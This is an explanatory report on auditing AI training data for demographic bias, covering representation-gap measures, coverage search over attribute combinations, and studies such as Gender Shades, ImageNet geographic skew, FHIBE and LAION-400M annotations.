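# Dataset auditing, bias testing and counterfactual fairness analysis for AI training data

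## Three ways to look for bias in training data and models

Dataset auditing, bias testing and counterfactual fairness analysis are ways to find out whether a machine-learning system disadvantages people because of their race, sex, age or a similar characteristic. Banks, employers and courts use such systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or release before trial. Dataset auditors examine the records a system learned from. Bias testers run the finished system and compare its decisions for different groups of people. Counterfactual analysts take one person at a time and ask whether the decision would have been the same if, for example, that person had been a man instead of a woman. A clean result from one method is only weak evidence that the others would find no bias.

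### How a model learns from past cases

A lender might have a table of 1,000 past loan applicants, 900 men and 100 women. Each row gives one person's income, years in their current job and existing debts, as known to the lender when they applied. The last column records whether they later "repaid" or "defaulted". We'll assume for now that the lender gave all 1,000 a loan, so every row has an outcome. The table is the training data, and the last column holds the label, which is the recorded outcome the model has to predict.

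A learning algorithm derives the lending rule from labelled data. It starts with a formula whose adjustable weights determine how much factors such as income and debt count. It compares the formula's output with the labels, adjusts the weights to reduce the mismatches, and repeats this until further changes bring little gain. The result is a score $r(x)$, an estimate of the chance that a person with characteristics $x$ will repay. The lender picks a cut-off $t$ and approves anyone with $r(x) > t$. In this report, "predictor" means the trained model or its output for one person. In the usual notation, $X$ stands for the applicant's characteristics, $Y$ for the label and $\hat{Y}$ for the predictor.

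The letter $A$ stands for the protected attribute, a characteristic for which people must not face discrimination. United States law protects race, sex, religion, disability and place of birth, among other characteristics (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023, "Classification", in *Fairness and Machine Learning*). People who share a value of $A$ form a group. In the lender's case, the groups are men and women.

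Now 1,000 new people apply, again 900 men and 100 women. The model approves 540 of the men (60%) and 45 of the women (45%). One of the 55 refused women complains.

A dataset auditor would check who is in the table. Whether 100 women in 1,000 is too few depends on the share of women among would-be borrowers. If half are women, the shortfall is large, but if the lender finances lorries and one haulier in ten is a woman, there is no shortfall. The raw number matters as well as the share. If 80% of each group repay, the standard error of the estimated repayment rate is about 1.3 percentage points for 900 men and 4 points, three times as large, for 100 women. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, point out that even perfectly representative sampling does not solve this problem. A group that makes up 5% of the population will make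 up 5% of the sample, and the model will probably be less reliable for its members.

A bias tester would start with the gap between the 60% and 45% approval rates, which is a reason to look further but does not prove discrimination. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) warn in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* that a low approval rate may simply reflect a difference in creditworthiness. Researchers have also proposed many rival criteria for which rates should be equal.

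The woman herself wants to know something different, which is whether the lender would have approved her if she had been a man. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) use this kind of question to define fairness. They consider a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. Changing "F" to "M" on her form would not answer her question, because as a man she might also have had a different salary and work history. Finding a man with a similar file would not answer it either, since he is someone else. In *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that claims about what would have happened to an individual rest on assumptions about cause and effect that data alone cannot confirm.

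### Where the answers come apart

In a variation of this case, the table now holds 500 women and 500 men, but the last column records a loan officer's verdict, "good risk" or "bad risk", and the officers marked down women who were good risks. The model reproduces this bias and still approves 45% of women against 60% of men. Suresh and Guttag give a similar example with two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she collects more pictures of women. Her colleague has a hiring model trained on human ratings of candidates. He also collects more data on women, but nothing changes because the new ratings reflect the same prejudice as the old ones.

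Even without prejudiced labels, a group's share of the training data does not translate directly into its share of the output. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) consider an image generator that should depict women in each profession as often as women actually work in it. Matching women's share of each profession's training pictures to their real share of its workforce does not achieve this, and the researchers know of no training method that does.

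A model trained on data with few women can still approve men and women at the same rate. If the original table keeps its 100 women, but income, debt and job history predict repayment in exactly the same way for both sexes, what the model learns from the men applies equally well to the women, and it may approve 60% of each. An auditor would be right to report the shortage of women, though it did no harm here.

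Equal approval rates can in turn hide unequal treatment of individuals. Suppose the model approves 60 of the 100 women, the same rate as for men, and scores applicants lower for a gap in employment and higher for a low credit-card balance. Suppose also that fifteen women, including the complainant, were rejected because of an employment gap they would not have had as men, and another fifteen were approved because of a low balance they would not have had as men. The two effects cancel out in the approval rate, but the complainant would have been approved as a man.

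A similar tension arose over the Apple Card, a credit card that Apple launched with Goldman Sachs. In 2019 a woman was refused a higher credit limit although her credit record was better than her husband's and his limit was twenty times hers, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. The state regulator examined the underwriting data of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers and found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, as the law firm Orrick reported in *NYDFS finds credit card underwriting showed no evidence of wrongdoing* (2021). Both accounts can be true, because neither the regulator's finding about 400,000 applicants nor the husband's limit establishes how this woman would have fared as a man.

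Finally, a gap between groups can remain even when changing a person's group would not change any individual decision. Suppose the lender found its female applicants through a debt-advice charity and its male applicants through an employer's payroll scheme. The women carry more debt because of where the lender recruited them, not because they are women. Each refused woman would also have been refused as a man with the same debts. The gap between 60% and 45% is still there, and any unfairness lies in the recruitment. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that testing only the people a model judges can miss unfairness in how they came to be judged.

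### Where bias enters

Bias can enter at different points, and the remedy depends on where it entered. Four of these points are in the creation of the data.

*Selection of people.* Some people are missing from the table. Real lenders, unlike the invented one, learn about repayment only from applicants they lent to, a problem Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "selective labels". If earlier loan officers turned away most women with short work histories, the table has almost no data on how such women repay, and the model has to extrapolate from other people. Selection can also be geographic. Suresh and Guttag report that about 45% of the 1.2 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard dataset for image recognition, came from the United States, against 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it were worse at recognising some subjects, such as bridegrooms, in pictures from Pakistan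 or India.

Measurement can introduce bias when the same column records some people's circumstances more completely than others'. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of repayment histories that count only loans from formal banks. Immigrant communities have historically relied more on informal lending, so someone who repaid every debt to relatives and neighbours may appear to have no repayment record.

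*Labelling* carries a person's prejudices into the model when the label is that person's opinion. The loan officers' verdicts are one example. The *Introduction* to the Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan textbook gives another, the performance review that an employer uses to define a "good employee".

*The choice of what to predict.* The same textbook argues that creditworthiness is a construct invented for lending, not a trait people simply have or lack. The lender must therefore predict something it can record, such as default within a year, any late payment, or profit per loan. A model that accurately predicts late payments will give lower scores to people with irregular wages who pay late but always repay. Choosing the wrong target is worse than having an error in one of the input columns, because it is certain to pull the predictions away from what the lender meant to predict.

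Suresh and Guttag add later sources of bias, such as fitting a single model to groups that need different ones, testing it on unrepresentative cases, and using its scores in ways its builders did not foresee. Their categories overlap, and one system can have several kinds of bias at once.

### Two meanings of "bias"

To a statistician, an estimate is biased if it is wrong on average in one direction, whether or not a social group is involved. The textbook's example is a delivery service whose predicted arrival times are always a few hours too early. In ordinary speech, and in most writing about AI, bias means objectionable treatment of some group, which can occur even when the predictions are accurate. Suppose employers pay women less, women therefore default on loans more often, and a lender's model predicts the difference exactly. A statistician would find no bias in the predictions, but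 a woman refused a loan might still object to being denied credit because employers underpaid her.

Mitchell and colleagues distinguish statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, which accurate data record. More and better data can reduce statistical bias but not societal bias, because the dispute over societal bias is about how the world ought to be. In 2018 women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Suresh and Guttag note that Google nevertheless raised the proportion of women in its results. Maghool and Ceravolo (2026), in *The Gold in Bias*, say that bias has no meaning except relative to a stated goal or reference. That seems right for reading audits, since a finding of "bias" is incomplete until the auditor names the standard from which the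 data or the model departs.

### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

An obvious remedy is to remove the column for sex. Kusner and colleagues define this approach, fairness through unawareness, as considering an algorithm fair so long as it does not explicitly use a protected attribute. Goldman Sachs defended the Apple Card this way, saying "we do not know your gender or marital status". Some jurisdictions require this approach in consumer credit. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the United States bars lenders from collecting or using data on gender, Canada and the European Union allow them to collect it but not to use it in individual decisions, and Singapore allows both.

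Deleting the sex column makes matters worse for the dataset auditor. The table still contains 100 women, but nobody can count them anymore. When Coots and colleagues audited about 80,000 loans from an American online lender, they had to use estimates of each borrower's sex based on first names.

Deleting the protected attribute does not guarantee equal treatment of groups either, because other columns are proxies, variables that help predict it. Each proxy may be weak, but many together can predict the attribute well. If a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and a variable's average differs between them by a fifth of a standard deviation, guessing sex from that variable succeeds about 54% of the time. With 100 independent variables of that kind, the success rate is about 84%. In practice, how well the other columns predict the attribute varies. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit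 Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict sex from the other columns of a Taiwanese credit dataset. Their best score was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, which is weaker than their phrase "high fidelity" suggests.

Removing the column can also hurt the people it was meant to protect. INSEAD Knowledge gives an example that fits the invented lender well. Suppose the applicants with three years in their job are 90 men, of whom 70% repay, and 10 women, of whom 90% repay. The lender requires an 80% chance of repayment. A model that uses the applicants' sex approves the women and refuses the men. A model without that column can use only the combined repayment rate of 72%, so it refuses everyone. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) simulated the different legal regimes on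 a large public dataset from the lender Home Credit and found that barring the use of gender substantially increased discrimination. INSEAD Knowledge puts the increase at nearly 2.8 times, measured by how often approvals in each group turned out to be correct.

The effect does not always go in that direction. Coots and colleagues did not have access to their lender's own risk score, so they trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or sex. It slightly overestimated women's risk of default and clearly underestimated that of Black borrowers. Adding race and sex corrected both errors, but American law forbids this correction. In their simulation, it raised approvals by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants. Leaving the attributes out had therefore disadvantaged women and favoured Black applicants.

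The last way to look for bias is to ask whether a person would have been treated differently had they belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues give an example about car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to like red cars. Members of one race like red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. An insurer that prices only on car colour never looks at race, yet it charges members of that race more than it would have if they had belonged to another race. In a simple linear version, preference for red equals $A + U$, where $A$ is race and $U$ is aggressiveness. An insurer that knows $A$ can make the price fair by subtracting it and pricing on $U$.

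Adding the attribute back does not always remove bias, however. It works in the insurance example because race has no effect on accidents. Suppose instead that prejudiced employers turn women away, and some of those women then default on loans because they have no wage. A model that includes sex will predict those defaults more accurately, but a woman it refuses for that reason would still have got the loan if she had been a man.

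## What counts as a representation gap and how it is measured

A dataset has a representation gap when a group's share of it falls below that group's share of a stated reference population, or when the group's count falls below a stated minimum. Auditors have to state which standard they are using because "representative" has several meanings. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, surveyed 108 papers that introduced datasets at a 2021 machine-learning conference. Fifteen treated the data as a miniature of some population, 66 focused on covering the population's variety, and 10 called the data representative without giving a reason.

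### Proportional, equal or numerous enough

Under a proportional standard, each group's share of the data should match its share of the population. The Norwegian statistician Anders Kiær defended this idea in the 1890s, arguing that a well-chosen sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a whole country. Some of his colleagues thought the proposal dangerous (Chasalow and Levy, 2021, *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*). Under an equal standard, the data should contain the same number of records from each group, whatever the group's size. A minimum-number standard requires enough records from each group, whatever the group's share of the data, for a model to learn about its members and for a tester to measure the model's errors on them.

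The three standards conflict whenever a group is small. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard used a United States census survey that sorts people into nine racial categories, and Native Americans were 0.9% of the working Californians in it. A proportional sample of 1,000 would include 9 Native Americans. An equal sample would include about 111, which is twelve times their share of working Californians. If a tester needs 500 people from each group, both samples are too small. A proportional sample would need about 56,000 people to include 500 Native Americans.

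The choice also affects the model. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict income from two samples of about 31,000 Californians each. One sample was proportional by age, sex and race. The other favoured people with unusual combinations of characteristics, including far more from minorities. The model trained on the second sample had an average squared error about 5% higher (0.832 against 0.792), but the disparity between its predictions for White and Native American people was smaller (0.16 against 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1). A measure that takes people's actual incomes into account also improved. The experiment shows a trade-off between overall accuracy and group disparity, but neither of the last two measures is the error for Native Americans themselves, so their predictions may not have become more accurate.

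A proportional sample is the natural choice for estimating an average, such as the share of all borrowers who will default, but the size of the smallest group matters more than proportionality for comparing a model's errors across groups.

All three standards need a reference population. The case of the hauliers showed this for proportions, and it is just as true of the other two. For example, a sample of 500 women from one university meets a minimum of 500, but it is a poor guide to how a model will treat 70-year-old women.

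Bergman, Hendricks and colleagues (2023), in *Representation in AI Evaluations*, suggest asking what and whom a test set represents. They imagine a filter for Portuguese hate speech, used wherever people speak the language. A random sample of Portuguese web text would be mostly Brazilian, and a filter tested on it might do badly elsewhere. The word "bicha", for example, means "queue" in Portugal but is a slur in Brazil. Taking the same number of posts from each country might not be enough either. If Portugal had ten times as many distinct hateful phrases as Brazil, a thorough test would need more examples from Portugal, despite its smaller population.

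A measured representation gap also depends on when the reference population data were collected. In the 1880s, American life insurers paid Black customers two-thirds of the standard benefit for the same premium, and justified this with death rates from the 1870 census and other sources. As Chasalow and Levy describe, opponents replied that figures gathered so soon after slavery could not represent the future, and that equal treatment was a right regardless of the statistics.

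Dataset makers often leave the comparison out. In *Analyzing Representation and Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Vinasiththamby (2026) examined three face datasets and found large demographic imbalances in two of them, MORPH-II and VGGFace2. Documentation sometimes described datasets as diverse even though some groups were badly underrepresented.

### Comparing shares

The simplest measure is the representation difference, the share of the advantaged group minus the share of the disadvantaged group. With $n_a$ records from the advantaged group and $n_d$ from the disadvantaged one, and no other groups,

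$$RD = \frac{n_a - n_d}{n_a + n_d}.$$

The gap is 0 when the groups are the same size and 1 when the disadvantaged group is absent. For the lender with 900 men and 100 women, it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

The difference between two groups' shares of a dataset doesn't account for their shares of the reference population. A tenth of hauliers are women, so the difference between men's and women's shares is 0.8 in the population too. An auditor should therefore subtract the population's difference from the dataset's before calling anything a gap. The measure also ignores the size of the dataset, so nine men and one woman score 0.8, as do 900 men and 100 women.

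With more than two groups, an auditor can use an index of evenness. DataEval's *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of a software package for checking datasets, describes two, both scaled so that 1 means equal shares and 0 means everyone is in one group. The lender's table scores 0.22 on the Simpson index and 0.47 on the Shannon index, so an auditor could make the same table look about twice as even by switching index. Both indices give equal shares the highest score, whatever each group's share of the population.

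A goodness-of-fit test does use a reference population. If $O_i$ is the number of records from group $i$, and $E_i$ the number expected if the dataset had the population's proportions, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}.$$

Suppose a lender's table has 100 women and 900 men, and half of would-be borrowers are women. The expected count is then about 500 of each sex, and the chi-squared statistic is 400²/500 + 400²/500 = 640. With two groups, random sampling would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. If 12% of would-be borrowers are women, the expected counts are 120 and 880, and the statistic is 3.79, so the table passes because it is just below the 3.84 threshold.

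Whether a table passes depends heavily on the number of records. With the same shares in a table of 10,000, the statistic rises to 37.9 and the table fails. A table of a million people with 10% women fails against a reference of 10.1%, a difference of no practical importance. A table of 20 applicants with two women passes against a reference of 25%. An auditor should therefore report the size of the gap alongside the test result.

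The test also assumes that the records are independent, which six photographs of the same woman are not. Passing the test on sex does not show that the women in the table resemble women in the population in age or income. Sometimes nobody knows the population's proportions. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that it is then impossible to demonstrate that a sample is representative.

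### Gaps in combinations of attributes

A dataset can have plenty of women and plenty of older people but hardly any older women. If an auditor classifies face photographs by 2 sexes, 6 skin types, 5 age bands and 7 world regions, there are 2 × 6 × 5 × 7 = 420 combinations, or cells, so 10,000 photographs average about 24 per cell. Real collections are spread much less evenly across the cells. If 3% of the photographs show people over 70, 5% show the darkest skin type, 4% come from one region and half show women, and these attributes are unrelated, the expected number with all four attributes is 0.3 in 10,000.

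A list of hundreds of sparse cells is hard to act on. In *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) devised a method that reports only the broadest gaps. They describe each group by a pattern, which fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the rest open. For example, "older women" fixes age and sex but leaves skin type open. A pattern's coverage is the number of records that match it, and a pattern is uncovered if that number is below a threshold. The broadest gaps are the maximal uncovered patterns, meaning those for which dropping any one fixed value always gives a covered pattern.

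Here is an invented set of 120 photographs, with a threshold of 10.

| | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Younger men | 40 | 7 |
| Older men | 20 | 3 |
| Younger women | 30 | 14 |
| Older women | 6 | 0 |

The search goes from broad patterns to narrow ones.

1. Leave every attribute open. All 120 photographs match, so the search continues.
2. Fix one attribute. There are 70 men and 50 women, 91 younger and 29 older people, 96 with lighter skin and 24 with darker skin. Every pattern is covered.
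3. Fix two attributes, which gives twelve patterns. Older women (6) and older people with darker skin (3) are below the threshold. Since all the broader patterns are covered, both gaps are maximal. Men with darker skin number exactly 10 and are covered.
4. Fix all three. The search skips any cell inside a gap it has already found, because a subgroup cannot have more members than the group containing it. That removes three of the eight cells. Of the other five, only younger men with darker skin (7) fall short. Younger men, men with darker skin and younger people with darker skin are all covered, so this gap is maximal too.

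The auditor has three gaps to examine instead of six uncovered patterns. One new photograph can count towards several gaps, so the auditor may need to collect fewer. Seven more photographs of older women with darker skin would bring older women to 13 and older people with darker skin to 10, whereas filling those two gaps separately would take eleven. Some three-way cells would still have too few photographs, and the auditor has to decide how fine a division is worth the extra collection.

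This top-down search is slow when most of the broad patterns are covered, so Asudeh and colleagues also wrote a bottom-up version and a third algorithm that quickly finds an uncovered pattern, moves up to the broadest gap containing it, and then skips every pattern that contains that gap or falls within it. Whichever algorithm is used, the number of maximal gaps can grow exponentially with the number of attributes. A sample of 1,000 Airbnb listings with 13 attributes had several thousand maximal gaps at a threshold of 50.

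They also tested the method on records of 6,889 criminal defendants, which the news organisation ProPublica had published while investigating a tool for predicting reoffending. With a threshold of 10, each value of sex, age, race and marital status was covered on its own, but combinations of values produced 65 maximal gaps, 19 of them in pairs of attributes. The data included only two widowed Hispanic people, both of whom had reoffended, so a model could easily learn a false link between that group and reoffending. Someone who knows the subject has to review the gaps, because some combinations, such as widowed teenagers, hardly exist in reality.

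The minimum number of records per group is also a judgement. Asudeh and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of about 30, and when they added records from a missing group in their own trial, the gains in accuracy slowed at about 40. The number a model needs depends on how much the group differs from everyone else.

### Why small groups defeat testing

A model may learn something about a group from thirty records, but thirty are too few to measure how well it performs on that group. If a face classifier makes one error on 20 images of older women, the observed error rate is 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1% to 25%. The test therefore can't show whether the classifier works well or badly for older women. Even with no errors on the 20 images, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as nearly 17%.

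With 25 errors in 500 images, the observed rate is again 5%, but the interval narrows to about 3% to 7%. Collecting 500 images for each of the 420 cells would take 210,000 photographs, each of a different person. Testers therefore usually merge cells, for example by reducing six skin types to two, and accept that the average may hide a problem confined to one of the original six.

### Gender Shades

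The best-known study of a representation gap, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), made this compromise. It first examined two existing benchmarks, sets of face photographs that researchers used to compare systems. It classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-point scale from dermatology, and called types I to III lighter and IV to VI darker. In IJB-A, a United States government benchmark designed for geographic variety, 79.6% of the 500 people had lighter skin, and only 4.4% (22 people) were women with darker skin. In the other benchmark, Adience, 86.2% had lighter skin.

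They then built their own benchmark from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations lay towards opposite ends of the skin-type scale. Darker women made up 21.3% of the set, darker men 25.0%, lighter women 23.3% and lighter men 30.3%. In April and May 2017 they used the benchmark to test three commercial products that labelled a face as male or female. The table gives the products' error rates.

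| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of "female" or "male" labels that were wrong. However, their numbers are consistent only if the error rate is the share of each group's faces that the product got wrong, which is also the natural way to read them.

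Overall accuracy hides most of the problem. Microsoft's product was right 93.7% of the time, but darker women accounted for about 70% of its mistakes. The benchmark included about 270 darker women, which gives IBM's 34.7% error rate for that group a 95% interval of roughly 29% to 40%, so the small sample does not explain the result. Poor photographs do not fully explain it either, because the three products still misclassified between 24% and 36% of darker women in the South African portraits alone, which were consistent in pose and lighting.

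The study showed that two benchmarks contained few darker-skinned women and that three products from 2017 performed much worse on these women. It did not examine the products' training data, which the companies had not disclosed. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that some facial shapes or styles common among darker-skinned women might have been rare in that data, which is plausible but untested. They also did not test face recognition, which matches a face to a particular person. According to Bergman and colleagues, a later audit by Raji and Buolamwini found smaller disparities in the targeted companies' systems.

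### Geographic skew in image datasets

For *No Classification without Representation* (2017), Shankar, Halpern and colleagues studied two public datasets and models trained on them, so they could look at the training data. They estimated each picture's country from its web address and surrounding information. In Open Images, they could place about 2 million of the 9 million pictures. More than 32% of those came from the United States, and 60% came from six countries in North America and Europe. China supplied 1% and India 2%, though each has more than a sixth of the world's people.

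The 45% American share that Suresh and Guttag give for ImageNet comes from the same study. They apply it to the 1.2 million pictures in the 2012 version, but Shankar and colleagues calculated it from the pictures whose country they could identify in the 2011 release, which has 14 million. Shankar and colleagues could identify the country for a smaller proportion of ImageNet than of Open Images, and the pictures they identified may not have been typical of the rest in either dataset.

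One set of test pictures came from people in Hyderabad, India, who were asked to find web pictures from their own communities that matched given labels. Models trained on ImageNet or Open Images were much less likely to recognise the bridegrooms in these pictures than those in the standard test pictures. The ImageNet model tended to label the Indian bridegrooms "chain mail", a kind of armour. In a separate comparison across countries, the Open Images model was confident about American bridegrooms and erratic about those from Ethiopia and Pakistan. For some other labels, it performed similarly across countries.

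Shankar and colleagues found both a skew in the training data and a matching weakness in the models, which *Gender Shades* could not do. They did not retrain a model on a more balanced dataset, so they did not show that the skew caused the weakness. Their test pictures came from search tools that rely partly on image classifiers. If those tools missed the bridegrooms that are hardest to recognise, the true weakness could be larger.

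### Evaluation sets built with consent

Both studies used photographs of people who had not agreed to take part, whereas participants in Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) gave informed consent. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, describe 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Participants can withdraw their images at any time without losing their payment. The median payment for those pictured was twelve times the local minimum wage. Participants also reported their own ancestry and pronouns, while Buolamwini and Gebru had to infer sex from names, titles and appearance. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, say the dataset is meant for evaluating fairness and robustness, so it is a test set and does not by itself fill gaps in training data.

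Earlier datasets collected with consent were narrower. The second version of Casual Conversations, a video dataset, has nearly three times as many people as FHIBE, but none are from Africa or Europe, and it mostly shows heads and shoulders facing the camera. FHIBE includes whole bodies, varied settings and detailed annotations of body parts, so testers can use it for tasks such as estimating a person's pose. Xiang and colleagues used it to show that models performed worse on older people, a bias they say nobody had documented before.

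FHIBE is not proportional to the world's population. About 45% of its images come from Africa and 6% from North America. An earlier estimate put those shares at 3% and 48% for COCO, a widely used image dataset. This reversal helps testers find errors that older benchmarks missed, as long as results are reported by group. An overall score would mostly reflect performance on people in Africa and Asia.

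FHIBE still has the problem of small groups. Dividing its images by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin type gives 1,234 groups, with a median of nine images each. If a model makes no mistakes on nine independent images, its true error rate for that group could still be as high as 34%. The uncertainty is greater in practice because FHIBE has about six images of each main participant, so nine images may show only two people.

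## Auditing web-scale datasets that record nothing about who is in them

The invented lender's table has a column for sex, and participants in FHIBE stated their own pronouns and ancestry. The millions or billions of pictures and pages copied from the web to train image generators and language models usually come with no such information. An auditor who wants to know how many women or Black people are in the data has to infer it from faces, clothes or wording, and at that scale the auditor has to use software. The software's mistakes can look exactly like an imbalance in the data.

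### Labelling 200 million strangers

LAION-400M is a public collection of about 400 million pictures from the web, each paired with its alt text, the short description a web page attaches to it. Developers use it to train models that connect pictures with words. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) set out to label every person in the collection. LAION distributes only links to the pictures, and about 9% of the pictures were no longer available when the team downloaded the collection in September 2022.

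The team first ran an object detector, which draws a box around each person. They set its confidence threshold low because they could discard false boxes later but could not recover people it had missed. The detector drew 276.8 million boxes. An annotator who checked 200 pictures found the boxes correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. The team then dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because software and human annotators no longer agreed reliably about gender below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

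To train a gender classifier, they first asked three multimodal language models, which can answer questions about pictures, whether each of 3 million boxes showed only men, only women, both, or no clear gender. They kept 25,000 boxes for each answer, almost all of them boxes on which all three models agreed, and trained the classifier on 80% of these. On the test boxes, its labels matched the agreed ones 97.2% of the time. This overstates its accuracy, because the test included very few boxes on which the models had disagreed. On two other datasets, which people had labelled, the classifier scored 95% and 90%.

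For race and ethnicity, the team also used the alt text. For each of seven categories, they collected a million boxes from pictures whose alt text mentioned an associated country or group. They kept a box as an example of a category, such as "South Asian", only if all three models also chose that category. All three models matched the alt text for 33.5% of the boxes collected for "Black" but only 2.7% of those collected for "Latino". The resulting classifier labeled about 87% of the test boxes correctly.

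Finally, two people labelled 648 images by hand. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of images on which two labellers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. For race and ethnicity, kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people. If all eight labels (the seven categories and "unclear") were equally common, chance agreement would be 12.5%, and these values would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of images. The classifier therefore matches a person's judgement almost as well as a second person does. Neither figure shows how often anyone was right about the ancestry of the people in the pictures.

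### Who is in the pictures, and beside which words

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show White people, roughly four times the share that show Black people, the next largest group. Race or ethnicity is unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people make up over half of the rest.

To look for associations with crime, the team then found every picture whose alt text included one of 63 words such as "burglar", "terrorist" and "fraud", and compared each group's share of these pictures with its share of the whole dataset. The share of men was 57% higher among the crime-related pictures. It was 51% higher for Black people and 206% higher for Middle Eastern people, while the shares of White and East Asian people were both 22% lower. A 206% increase means a group with 2% of all pictures would have about 6% of the crime-related ones.

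These numbers do not show that the captions call the people criminals. A man in a picture captioned with the word "arrest" may be the suspect, the police officer or the lawyer. The list also includes "battery", which can mean a phone battery as well as the crime. The man's role may matter little in training, since the model learns to match the picture with the words either way.

### Does the imbalance pass into the models?

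Shankar and colleagues could compare training data with model behaviour for only a few labels. Girrbach and colleagues had labels for all of LAION-400M, so they could make this comparison across thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client".

For each word $c$, bias in the data was measured on the captions that contained $c$ and whose pictures showed only women or only men. The measure, $x_c$, was the proportion of these captions whose pictures showed women.

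They then measured each model's bias, $y_c$, for the same word. CLIP turns pictures and words into lists of numbers, so that a matching picture and word get similar lists. For CLIP, they took the word's average similarity to a set of pictures of women, subtracted its average similarity to pictures of men, and divided by the standard deviation of the similarities. Stable Diffusion generates images, so they asked it for "A picture of a sailor", and likewise for the other words. They aimed for 100 images per word that each showed one person of recognisable gender, and $y_c$ was the proportion showing women.

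The last step was to fit a straight line through the words,

$$y_c = \alpha + \beta x_c + e_c, \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c e_c^2}{\sum_c (y_c - \bar{y})^2},$$

where $e_c$ is the error for each word and $\bar{y}$ is the average bias of the model. $R^2$ is the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for. On a list of 2,261 words, it was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71 for one CLIP model, depending on which pictures of men and women the team used, and 0.64 and 0.63 for two versions of Stable Diffusion. They summarise this by saying that direct co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in the models. The fit was weaker on a second list of 356 words, which included more adjectives. Results for race were inconclusive, because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

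The "60–70% of gender bias" figure is an $R^2$, which describes differences in bias between words, not the overall level of bias. Suppose women appear in 30%, 50% and 70% of the training pictures for three words, and a model generates women 10%, 30% and 50% of the time. $R^2$ is 1, a perfect prediction, even though the model generates women 20 points less often for every word. Similarly, Stable Diffusion produced mainly men for many words that mostly accompanied women in the training data.

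The fit does not prove that the co-occurrences caused the bias either. If most sailors are men, most large collections of web pictures will show mostly male sailors, so a collection that a model was not trained on might predict its bias nearly as well. The Stable Diffusion result is partly an example of this, since those versions were trained on subsets of the later and larger LAION-5B. A causal link is more plausible for the CLIP models, which were trained on LAION-400M, but the cause might still be something else in the captions that correlates with the direct co-occurrences. Testing this would require changing the proportion of women for some words, retraining the model and checking whether its bias changed for those words and not for others.

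The remaining 30–40% includes errors in the gender labels and indirect associations, where a word picks up a bias from other words that often appear near it. This share therefore does not measure what the models add by themselves. Replacing the line with a curve raised $R^2$ by only one to three points.

### How a classifier can create or hide a gap

Suppose a share $p$ of the people in a dataset are women. A classifier correctly labels a share $s$ of the women, and wrongly labels a share $f$ of the men as women. The auditor will measure

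$$q = sp + f(1-p), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

If half the people in a dataset are women, and a classifier recognises 90% of the women and mislabels 2% of the men as women, the measured share of women is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 46%, which creates a false gap of 8 points between men and women. If only 40% are women, and the classifier recognises 98% of them but mislabels 15% of the men, the measured share is 48.2%, and the real gap of 20 points shrinks to less than 4. An auditor who knows both error rates can recover the true share of women, which in the second case is (0.482 − 0.15) / (0.98 − 0.15) = 0.40.

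Classifier errors distort the estimated sizes of small groups the most. If a group makes up 1% of a dataset, and the classifier recognises 90% of its members but wrongly assigns 2% of everyone else to it, the group will appear to make up 2.9%.

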